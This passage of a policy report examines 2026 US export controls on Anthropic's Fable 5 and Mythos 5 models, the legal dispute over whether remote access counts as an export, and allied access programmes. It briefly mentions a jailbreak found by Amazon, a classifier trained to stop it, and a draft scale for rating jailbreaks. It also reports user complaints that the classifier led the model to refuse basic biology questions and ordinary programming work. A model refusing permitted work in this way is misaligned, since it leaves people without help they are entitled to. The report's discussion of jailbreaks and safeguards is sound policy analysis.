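- **Standards:** Anthropic works with the government and its competitors on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic had already been working with the government on pre-release tests for nearly two years, and an executive order of 2 June had invited developers to submit models voluntarily. The shutdown gave developers more reason to accept. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's procedure.

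Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on added ability, since weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale might have helped in June, when the two sides had no agreed way to judge whether the jailbreak was serious.

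Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and became available through the cloud companies soon afterwards. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes user complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted more programming tasks.

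### How far the order was about foreigners

The written rule concerned nationality, and so did Lutnick's stated fear of foreign military intelligence. That fear may explain why he included allies, since a spy agency can get access through a company in a friendly country. The suspicions about China and the South Korean company also suggest that nationality was the concern, and the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were all American.

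The government's dealings over Fable 5 suggest a different purpose. Before the letter arrived, officials had asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it for everyone. Americans could use Amazon's technique as easily as anyone else, and an American criminal with a jailbroken Fable 5 would also have been a danger. Anthropic already refused customers in China and Russia, so the users it newly had to exclude were mainly people in other countries and foreigners living in the United States.

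The settlement is the best evidence that nationality was not the main problem. If it had been, one would expect Anthropic to have promised to check it, but neither Lutnick's reported conditions nor Anthropic's published commitments include such a promise. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed about access by foreign nationals. A student in Lyon could use Fable 5 again on 1 July without showing a passport. The new classifier works the same way on Americans as on foreigners, though officials could argue that it made passport checks unnecessary by keeping foreign spies away from Mythos's abilities.

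The rule about foreigners was probably in large part a way to get Fable 5 off the market quickly, using a law written for exports. But the government did care which foreign organisations had Mythos 5. Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington over Mythos 5 for its international partners when Fable 5 returned to users worldwide.

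## Whether US export law reaches remote use of a model

When Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, he relied on a claim, untested in court, that a company exports a model by answering a foreigner's prompts. US export law plainly covers sending a model's weights abroad. It probably doesn't cover keeping the weights at home and sending answers abroad, though it may cover a few particular answers. Nobody can be sure, because Lutnick withdrew the order before a judge could rule on it.

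### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS, the department's export control office, carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover almost all goods, software and "technology" in the United States. "Technology" here means information for developing, producing or using goods or software. BIS requires a licence only for certain items, destinations, users or uses, so most of what the regulations cover can be exported without one.

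Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, a company exports an item when it ships or transmits it out of the country. Emailing a drawing of a turbine blade from Ohio to Toronto is an export. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States is also an export, so if a visiting Canadian engineer studies the drawing at the factory in Ohio, the company has exported it to Canada.

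A release happens when a foreigner inspects something and learns technology or source code from it, or when somebody passes the technology or code to a foreigner in speech or writing. This wording dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), published years before anyone sold access to a chatbot.

Two exclusions matter for AI. The regulations do not apply to most software and technology that the owner has published without restricting further distribution. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer executes, is also not a deemed export, although giving them its source code, the version programmers write and read, is.

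| What happens | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic copies Fable 5's weights to a data centre in Frankfurt | Yes |
| A Canadian employee in San Francisco works directly with the weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A lawyer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question and reads the answer | Disputed |
| Meta publishes a model's weights for anyone to download | No, because published items are outside the regulations |

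The answer in the Canadian employee's case is only probable, because weights, like object code, are long lists of numbers that a computer can use and a person can't read. Most lawyers nevertheless treat weights as technology. The first two cases would need a licence only if BIS had imposed a requirement that covered them.

### How BIS can require a licence by letter

BIS usually imposes a licence requirement by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can instead send one company a private "is-informed" letter that names the items and exports of concern and requires a licence immediately. BIS doesn't have to seek public comment first. The company can apply for a licence but may not make the export while it waits. Violating the requirement can lead to up to twenty years in prison, according to Business Law Today (2026).

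According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has regularly sent such letters to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, and public restrictions often follow. In August 2022, for instance, BIS wrote to Nvidia about its most powerful AI chips, and in October it published a rule for the whole industry. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received letters again in 2025.

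The procedure makes sense when a company is about to ship something sensitive and a public rule would take months. But it binds only the company that gets the letter. OpenAI remained free to sell GPT-5.5 to foreigners in June 2026, even though Anthropic found in tests that GPT-5.5 could detect the same software flaws.

The June letter was also far broader than the earlier ones, which covered particular customers in China. Lutnick's licence requirement covered "any destination worldwide" and any foreign person "wherever located", according to the copy that News Times quotes. Lutnick also applied the deemed-export rule in full. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the Biden administration, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that his colleagues had generally exempted new technologies from the rule because they worried about the effect on businesses in the United States.

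### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Biden administration had already tried to control models by country through a public rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in its last week in office. The rule mainly limited exports of advanced chips but also required licences for the weights of the most powerful closed models.

The threshold for a model was 10^26 operations (individual calculations) during training, roughly what 30,000 of the best chips of the time could do in a hundred days. Models with published weights were exempt.

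The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from 18 close allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could receive the weights without an individual licence if they met security conditions. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Most countries were in the middle tier. Exporters generally needed a licence to send them the weights, and the rule capped chip exports to each country. This tier included some US allies, such as Poland.

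The rule also applied to models that Americans had not made. If a company trained a closed model above the threshold on advanced American chips in a foreign data centre, the weights were subject to US export law wherever they were sent next, even if the model was fine-tuned or compressed.

But the rule covered only weights, as the law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bank in Warsaw would have had trouble getting a copy of a frontier model to run on its own computers, but it could have kept sending prompts to the same model over an API without anyone needing a licence.

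The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. In practice the administration stopped enforcing the rule, but the clause on foreign-trained weights was still in the Bureau of Industry and Security's online regulations in August 2026. So when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the export regulations contained an unenforced control on weights and no control on remote use of a model.

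### The provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick based the June order on one regulation and one section of the Act. Both give Commerce powers, but neither is well suited to a worldwide ban.

The regulation is section 744.22, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that they will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. Russia's GRU is one of the services it names.

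Lutnick's requirement also covered Canadians, Germans and Japanese. The government's best defence is that the regulation applies to the listed services "wherever located", and that a GRU officer can open an account in Berlin under a false name. On this argument, if Anthropic can't tell him from a German, any German account could be his. The problem is real, but the argument turns a power over specific exports into a power over all of them. It would also apply to American accounts, since a GRU officer could as easily pose as an American.

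The order would have severely affected ordinary foreign customers if it had lasted, because under the same regulation BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial. That presumption is sensible for a sale to the GRU, but it would also have applied to a Canadian law firm that wanted to use Fable 5 to summarise contracts.

50 USC 4817 covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It expressly allows interim controls by letter, which helps the government, but only for technologies that the government has identified through a regular process involving several departments and a public comment period (text on FindLaw). In June, House members asked Commerce whether it had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026, question 2).

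Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that no other department had to review the decision. Section 744.22 supports his answer because it has no such requirement. His answer is hard to reconcile with the text of section 4817, unless the government had already identified frontier models as an emerging technology. In 2018, Commerce included artificial intelligence in a list of possible emerging technologies on which it asked for comments. But that was a request for ideas about a whole field, which is hard to treat as a finding about Fable 5.

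Commerce also may not use section 4817 to control material that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects as "informational materials", such as books, films and news reports. The section refers to this protection directly, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is mistaken, at least for section 4817, in treating it as a restriction on sanctions that export law lacks. If Claude's answers count as informational materials, which nobody has decided, Lutnick could not have relied on that section to stop them.

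### Whether an answer releases the model

Even if Commerce was entitled to control Fable 5 itself, it would still have to show that Anthropic exports the model when the model answers a question. For the lawyer in Toronto, that means showing that the model leaves the United States. For a French engineer in Boston, it means showing that Anthropic releases the model's technology or source code to her.

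A remote user of Fable 5 receives no part of the model. The weights, architecture and code stay on computers that Anthropic controls, and the user gets only text. Harvard Law Review notes that when BIS adopted its definition of "release" in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't one either. For a release to occur, the foreigner has to learn the technology, and a person can use Fable 5 without learning any of its weights.

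The rule on object code supports the same conclusion. Giving the French engineer a copy of a controlled program in object code while she was in Boston would not be a deemed export, even though she could take the program apart and perhaps reconstruct some of the source. With Fable 5 she gets no copy, so it would be odd to count her remote use as a release. The comparison helps less in Toronto, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. The argument there rests on the simpler point that only the answer, not the model, crosses the border.

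BIS's treatment of cloud computing is the most awkward precedent for the government. In three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS considered companies that let customers use computers or software over the internet. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, BIS concluded in the first that a cloud provider is not the exporter when a customer uses the provider's machines to create technology and then downloads it. In the second, BIS decided that the provider did not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who could access customers' controlled data. Mayer Brown reads the three opinions as consistently treating remote access to cloud software as not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026.

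These opinions don't fit AI models perfectly. A customer who rents computing power does their own work on the provider's machine, but when the lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 for a piece of code, Anthropic's model writes it. If that code needed an export licence, Anthropic would have a harder time than a cloud provider arguing that the customer had made it. That argument concerns only the code, however, and the opinions remain strong evidence that merely using the model is not an export of the model.

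Anthropic's possible defence that Fable 5 is publicly available looks weaker than its supporters suggest. Harvard Law Review suggests the company might escape the regulations altogether, because they exclude software that is widely available to the public. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, but the exclusion covers items that the owner has made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Anthropic has never published the weights, and it restricts who may use the service and for what. The exclusion fits an open-weight model much better, with the strange result that a company could take a dangerous model outside export law by publishing its weights. McGuire doubted that the administration could permit an open-weight Mythos if it took its own reasoning in June seriously.

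### The government's best replies

The most promising reply is that the law might cover a model's answers rather than the model itself. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) separates three things that Commerce might control: the weights, particular outputs, and any use of the running model. The weights are legally the easiest to control, but doing so would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. Outputs might be covered because the regulations define technology as information for developing, producing or using certain items, and a model's answer is information.

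Since 2022 the US control list has included some technology for developing "intrusion software", which is software that defeats a computer's defences. If Mythos 5 explained to a foreign intelligence officer how to build such a program, the explanation could well be controlled technology. Anthropic would clearly have released it, because the officer would have read it on his screen. The result would be the same if an American engineer had emailed him the explanation.

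This theory justifies banning only some answers, but Lutnick banned all of them, even the help the French engineer might want with a birthday speech. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick never identified the items that Anthropic's models were supposedly needed to develop or use. Harvard Law Review adds that because future answers do not exist yet, a ban on using the model comes close to controlling potential access, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

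The government could still defend a complete ban as a precaution if Anthropic had no reliable way to stop the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein thinks the case for the ban depends on this, so the dispute is as much about how well the safeguards worked as about the law. On that reasoning, a narrower order would have been easier to defend. Commerce could have required a licence only for answers that contain controlled attack technology and left Anthropic to block them. The settlement came close to this in practice, since Anthropic got Fable 5 back after training a classifier to stop Amazon's technique.

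The government can also argue that Anthropic releases Claude bit by bit if a Chinese company can use enough of its answers to reproduce part of what it can do, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review again responds by comparing the model to software distributed as object code. A skilled person can work back from object code to source code, but the regulations still don't treat handing over object code as a release.

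That answer handles the text of the regulations well but understates the evidence on distillation, which already happens in practice if Anthropic's reports about Chinese companies are right. Even so, a student model is trained to imitate the original's answers and never receives its weights. The argument from distillation also works only for customers who collect answers in bulk. Someone in Toronto who asks Fable 5 one question about a contract doesn't receive a measurable part of the model. Distillation might therefore support a limit on volume or a ban on particular companies, but hardly a ban on every foreigner.

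Commerce could also point to its rules on passwords, since an API key resembles a password. Under those rules, a company that knowingly gives someone a password or key needs the same authorisation as it would need to hand over the controlled technology behind it. But the rule depends on what the key opens, and an API key lets the customer send questions and receive answers without being able to download the weights.

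### Other laws that come closer

Much of the difficulty comes from using a law about items to control a service. Other US powers deal with services more directly.

The rule that comes closest to covering remote use is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*. Issued in January 2021, it restricted what Americans may do to support foreign military intelligence, even when no controlled item is involved. If Anthropic knew that an account belonged to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, Commerce could treat the service itself as forbidden support without proving that an answer exports anything. This seems a much better legal basis for acting on the worry about spies that Lutnick expressed. However, it would not have supported a ban on Canadians, which may explain why he did not use it.

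The Treasury can also restrict services. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based ones, as Harvard Law Review notes. But the Treasury acts under the emergency powers law that protects informational materials, and it would normally need to declare whom it was sanctioning and why. It would be hard to justify sanctioning every foreigner as a response to a threat from a few countries.

Commerce could also have published a rule. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for new items that BIS has not yet permanently classified. BIS used it in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images, and the control took effect at once. A similar rule in June 2026 could have set out which abilities in a model required a licence, and it would have applied to OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic. It would have been fairer and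 clearer than a letter, but on its own it would not have settled whether answering a prompt exports a model.

### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that makes litigation software, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had built its product on Fable 5 and had staff in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises the complaint, in which Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model, that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, and that Fable and its answers were protected informational materials. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled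 that it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

Commerce lifted the last of the controls a week later. Legion then dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. The court therefore never ruled on whether access is an export, or on any of the other arguments.

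Legion might have lost even if its reading of the regulations was the better one. People who think a federal agency has broken the law usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from it. That leaves mainly claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them. FedEx made both kinds of claim in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), challenging rules that held it responsible for illegal exports in its customers' parcels. It lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, where Legion also filed, and lost again on appeal in 2022, when the judges made clear that a challenger has to show an obvious overstep. *Out of Control*, a law journal article about another US export rule, calls such cases "relative long shots" because judges are reluctant to second-guess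 the government on national security.

Unlike FedEx, Legion could point out that BIS's own opinions contradicted the order, and that the House of Representatives had recently passed a bill to give BIS the power over remote access that Lutnick claimed it already had. I expect a judge would have found the order legally doubtful. I am much less certain that the judge would have struck it down under the FedEx standard, especially the part on Anthropic's foreign employees' access to the weights.

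A court may not answer the question for a long time. The provider has the most at stake in such an order but also the most to gain from a quick deal, and HSF Kramer advises companies in Anthropic's position that negotiation may work faster than a lawsuit. Once there is a deal, customers no longer have a reason to pursue their own cases. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, write that the governments of the countries where frontier models are made have shown they have "both the legal power and the political will" to decide who may use them. The June order is good evidence of the political will in the United States, but the government got its way without first establishing that it had the legal power.

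### The law in December 2026

Lutnick lifted the licence requirement but still described access to a hosted model as an export. On 26 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes almost the same words from his letter of 30 June, which lifted the requirement for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

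As far as is publicly known, BIS has not replaced the letter with a general rule on access to models. Old opinions suggest that providers need no licence to serve foreigners, but the government recently demanded one anyway. A cautious company will give more weight to the recent demand. Greenberg Traurig advises customers to find every internal tool that might pass a foreign colleague's request to a restricted model, including tools that switch to the newest model automatically.

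Commerce has done more to regulate chips. Its licence requirement of 19 November covers chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as an interim final rule aimed at remote access. In other countries, Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips that they could not lawfully import.

The November rule on chips is legally quite different from the June letter on models, although both limit what someone can do with a computer from far away. A chip in a data centre in Malaysia is a physical object that crossed a border, and nobody disputes that sending it there was an export. BIS can attach conditions to that export, including conditions on whom the data centre may serve, without claiming that renting out the chip is itself an export.

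When a model runs in Virginia, BIS has no export of weights to license. It could use the same method only where a company has placed the weights in a foreign data centre, as Microsoft does when it serves OpenAI's models to Chinese customers from Singapore. BIS could require a licence for sending the weights to Singapore and make it conditional on refusing certain customers. But Microsoft could then serve the same customers from data centres in the United States. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia can't avoid the chip rule so easily.

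The government has a clearer legal right to control large rentals of chips than use of a hosted model, and large rentals are easier to police than a stream of small requests. It also has a stronger reason to control them, because a Chinese developer that rents chips can train a model and keep the weights after the lease ends, whereas most people who use a hosted model keep only the answers.

BIS's authority is still incomplete, because a Chinese company can also rent chips inside the United States, which involves no chip export. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would close this gap by letting BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items under its control in much the same way as exports. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't have this power yet. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes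 passes a law to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has.

The bill was still pending at the end of June. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. It came out of the debate about rented chips, but its reasoning also applies to models, because a person who sends Fable 5 a prompt is remotely using software on a computer in the United States. If it becomes law, the government will no longer need to argue that an answer releases the model. BIS would still have to decide which models to control and which foreigners to keep out, and the bill would not stop it from doing so by private letter.

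## Selective access for US allies and approved organisations, 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic barred certain countries from their ordinary models and let almost everyone else sign up. However, nobody could use Anthropic's Mythos models without approval. Allied governments, which the earlier blocks had hardly affected, now had to request access. At first Anthropic decided who received it, but by the summer of 2026 US officials strongly influenced these decisions.

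### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in early April 2026 with about 50 partners, which used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. By the beginning of June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's 2 June announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications.

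Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of the new partners, it estimated a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of them maintain software that other organisations use, so a repair at one partner could also protect people in countries without a partner. Selecting partners this way was a sensible way to share out a scarce defensive tool, but it favoured countries with large software and infrastructure companies. A water company serving five million people would rank low, however weak its defences.

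Anthropic declined to name the new partners, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The most detailed account of where they were comes from one person familiar with the matter, who spoke to the Financial Times. TechCrunch cited the Financial Times, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* quotes TechCrunch. The countries listed are Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and eight in Europe: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Britain is missing, but the list is incomplete and covers only the June group, so British organisations may have been among the first 50.

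A country could be on this list without its government or banks having access to Mythos. No European bank had access by mid-June, according to *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star. Even the chosen organisations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The US order came ten days after the announcement, so some of them may not have used Mythos before the shutdown.

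US officials already had some influence over the list. Anthropic said it had spent several weeks working with the government and others before it expanded the project. The government reportedly approved 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50. The total is close to the 150 new partners that Anthropic announced, so these may be the same organisations. If so, Anthropic added about a third of them on its own.

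### "Trusted partners" at Evian

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Evian-les-Bains, France, three days after the shutdown. At the opening dinner on 15 June, several delegations talked to Howard Lutnick about letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the restricted models. One diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

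That left open the most important question, whether France itself or only companies could become trusted partners. If France could, its government could perhaps decide which French power companies and hospitals got Mythos. If only companies could, the US government would choose among them and the French government would have no more say than before.

Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, asked for something broader, an exemption that would restore British citizens' and companies' access to both Mythos and Fable. *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), an article in the partisan American outlet Human Events, relays a New York Post report in which an anonymous Trump administration official said that exempting another country would be "completely illogical" given the restrictions' purpose. The White House's statement to Reuters was milder. It mentioned "an open line of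 communication with our allies" and did not rule anything out.

The official's objection to Starmer's request was reasonable, because an exemption for everyone in Britain would also have given access to a Russian intelligence officer with a false British identity, the kind of user Lutnick said he feared. The objection applies much less to a short list of organisations, because American officials could vet each one. The other delegations were discussing such a list, so the official's refusal did not necessarily apply to their plan.

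The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that Europe needed the models to defend itself. According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, he considered it dangerous to deny allies a tool that could protect their energy, water, communications and health networks. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and led talks on the subject between G7 leaders and technology executives on 17 June.

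Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, appealed to American self-interest instead. At the working lunch that day, she said that European and American financial systems were interconnected and that sharing the best models was in their "mutual interest", The National reported. This was probably the better argument to put to Washington, because if criminals broke into a Frankfurt bank through a flaw that Mythos would have found, the bank's American partners might lose money too. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said the technology should be available to all countries but admitted that Europe had to catch up.

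The Europeans needed access to Mythos, but less urgently than they suggested, because fixes already lagged far behind the flaws it had found. However, many Glasswing partners also used Mythos to write fixes, so companies without it were slower at both finding and fixing flaws.

The summit did not settle the matter. Diplomats called the talks "delicate and evolving", and one source told Reuters not to expect a statement. Al Majalla treats "trusted partners" as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure, and warns that it would divide allies into those with broad access, limited access and none. Access already differed between allies to some extent, since Anthropic had chosen organisations in Belgium and, as far as is known, none in Poland.

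### Whom the letter of 26 June exempted

Nine days after the summit's last day, Lutnick let some organisations use Mythos 5 again, but all of them were American. His letter to Anthropic, which Axios quotes, ended the licence requirement for the following groups:

- the organisations in an attached list, Annex A, which had more than 100 American companies and institutions on it
- the foreign employees of those organisations
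- Anthropic's own foreign employees

Anthropic described the organisations as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Fortune, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

Access to Mythos 5 now depended on a person's employer. A British engineer could use it if she worked for a listed American power company, but not if she worked for a British one. The exemption covered exports as well as deemed exports, so it probably included foreign staff working abroad for a listed organisation. Lutnick had evidently decided that some foreigners were safe enough if an American organisation on his list employed them.

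Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, but not every foreign partner regained access to Mythos at once. On 1 July a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic about access through Glasswing, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. In the meantime the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work.

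| Who | Access to Mythos by the beginning of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Listed American organisations | Exempt from the licence requirement since 26 June |
| Partners in friendly countries | Chosen on 2 June, but still waiting for Anthropic and Washington to agree on Mythos 5 |
| South Korean telecommunications company, reportedly SK Telecom | Had access until US officials objected |
| European Union | Offered access in early June, lost it within days and was still asking |
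| Britain | Asked for a national exemption, which a US official rejected |

Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help work out the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". His complaint was about more than the delay, since a government on a list can still lose its place when Washington changes its mind, unless it helps write the rules. The issue was still in dispute when NATO's leaders met in Ankara in July, but Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected it to come up only in informal talks.

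### Review before release and GPT-5.6

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June, the day Anthropic announced its expansion of Glasswing. He asked AI companies to voluntarily give the government early access to new models for testing. He also told federal agencies to set up a formal process for assessing how good models are at hacking, with a deadline in August. As the press described the order, neither part gave officials the power to choose a company's customers.

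On 26 June OpenAI said it was restricting the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request. Anthropic announced the partial return of Mythos 5 a few hours later, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The first customers for GPT-5.6 were all in the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). OpenAI complained that such reviews were not sustainable.

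Anthropic was under an order and faced prison terms and fines if it served a foreigner without a licence. OpenAI had received a request, which it could in principle have refused, but refusing would have been risky two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's models by letter. Either way, a bank in Madrid could not use either company's newest model that day.

Axios later described the release of GPT-5.6 as staggered, so OpenAI's foreign customers faced a delay rather than a lasting ban. A delay matters more to a bank that wants to repair its software before attackers get a similar model than to one that wants a better chatbot. In early June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months. If Anthropic was right, a two-month wait would use up a sixth to a third of the time defenders had.

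### Who chose the customers

In July CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other organisations could use the newest models (reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic had chosen the partners in Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those in Daybreak, its own programme for security work. One of CNBC's sources said that such programmes would now need explicit government approval for each partner.

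The administration had also just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where the government and private companies are supposed to find and fix software flaws together. A person familiar with the matter said it would let the White House decide which companies got new models.

A White House official denied this, saying that the government does not approve private companies' releases, that any testing is voluntary, and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

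The denial is hard to believe as a general statement. Three weeks earlier, Lutnick had attached a list of permitted organisations to a letter and reserved the right to change it. He had also said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to approve Fable 5. The official may have meant only that no law required approval for future models, which was true. CNBC's account of what would happen next is less certain, because it relied on anonymous sources and described plans that the administration could still change.

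Later events support CNBC's account more than the White House's. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described a "trusted partner" programme that let companies use the most advanced models before their public release. American companies badly wanted to join, but there was confusion about who belonged to it. Diplomats at Evian had used the same name, but for an exception that would spare their countries or companies from a ban on foreigners.

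The confusion was a problem because a company that wants to be a trusted partner needs to know what the government looks for, whom to ask and whether it can appeal. Anthropic's ownership rule is at least available to read for companies that fail it. Without published criteria for trusted partners, companies with the best contacts in Washington have an advantage, and foreign companies probably have fewer contacts there than American ones.

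### The programme to export American AI

A year earlier, the same administration had wanted allies to use more American AI. In July 2025, Trump signed another executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, directing the Commerce Department to invite groups of American companies to put together complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. The government would help the chosen groups with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The stated aim was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, in practice mostly China.

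The two policies are easier to reconcile on paper than when selling to foreign buyers. The 2025 order required the packages to comply with export controls, so it did not guarantee every buyer the newest model. Most American models also stayed on sale throughout June 2026. A health ministry that had bought a package with an older Claude model would have lost nothing on 12 June, but one that had moved its software to Fable 5 that week would have had to move it back. That ministry would have good reason to ask American suppliers what the US government might withdraw in future.

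Lutnick was responsible for both policies. His department was supposed to persuade allies to rely on American AI, and it had also shown them, one Friday afternoon, that he could cut off their access to the best of it. David Sacks had publicly defended the June order, but when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, he wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," and warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules if Americans slowed themselves down.

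Trump seemed to think the allies had little choice. "We are leading everybody by a lot," he told Axios, and he criticised Europe for losing its enterprise. Some European governments acted as if he was right. In late June the EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other AI inputs, even though they were still waiting for access to Mythos.

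### Britain's testers

Britain had a better claim to early access than most countries because its government tests new models itself. Its AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, examines what advanced models can do and how people could misuse them. Leading companies had voluntarily let the institute test their models before release.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico's reporting in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already withheld its new Mythos 5.1, which was available only to a set of American organisations. The company said it was working with the US government to admit more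 partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible.

A senior American official gave two reasons: the developers are American, and the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing a new model with partners. The official also said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", which is difficult to reconcile with the White House's assurance in July that companies alone decided the scope of their releases.

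Wanting to repair American systems first makes some sense. A model that finds flaws in a government network is more dangerous while those flaws are open, and a head start of a few weeks could help. But the need for repairs is a weaker reason to withhold the model from the British institute than from a thousand foreign companies. The institute has a small, known staff, works for a close ally, and could find weaknesses in the safeguards that American testers had missed. Those findings would benefit American users too, but only if the institute got the model early enough for Anthropic to act on them.

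The administration reversed the request within about three weeks. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on a Telegraph report of 11 October, American developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the White House. The reversal seems to have taken effect, since the institute has now published test results for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1.

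Britain's experience shows how informal the system was. US officials asked two companies to hold models back in September and told them in October that they no longer had to, without publishing or repealing a rule. The British government could complain to Washington, but it had no written commitment to cite.

### How foreign organisations apply

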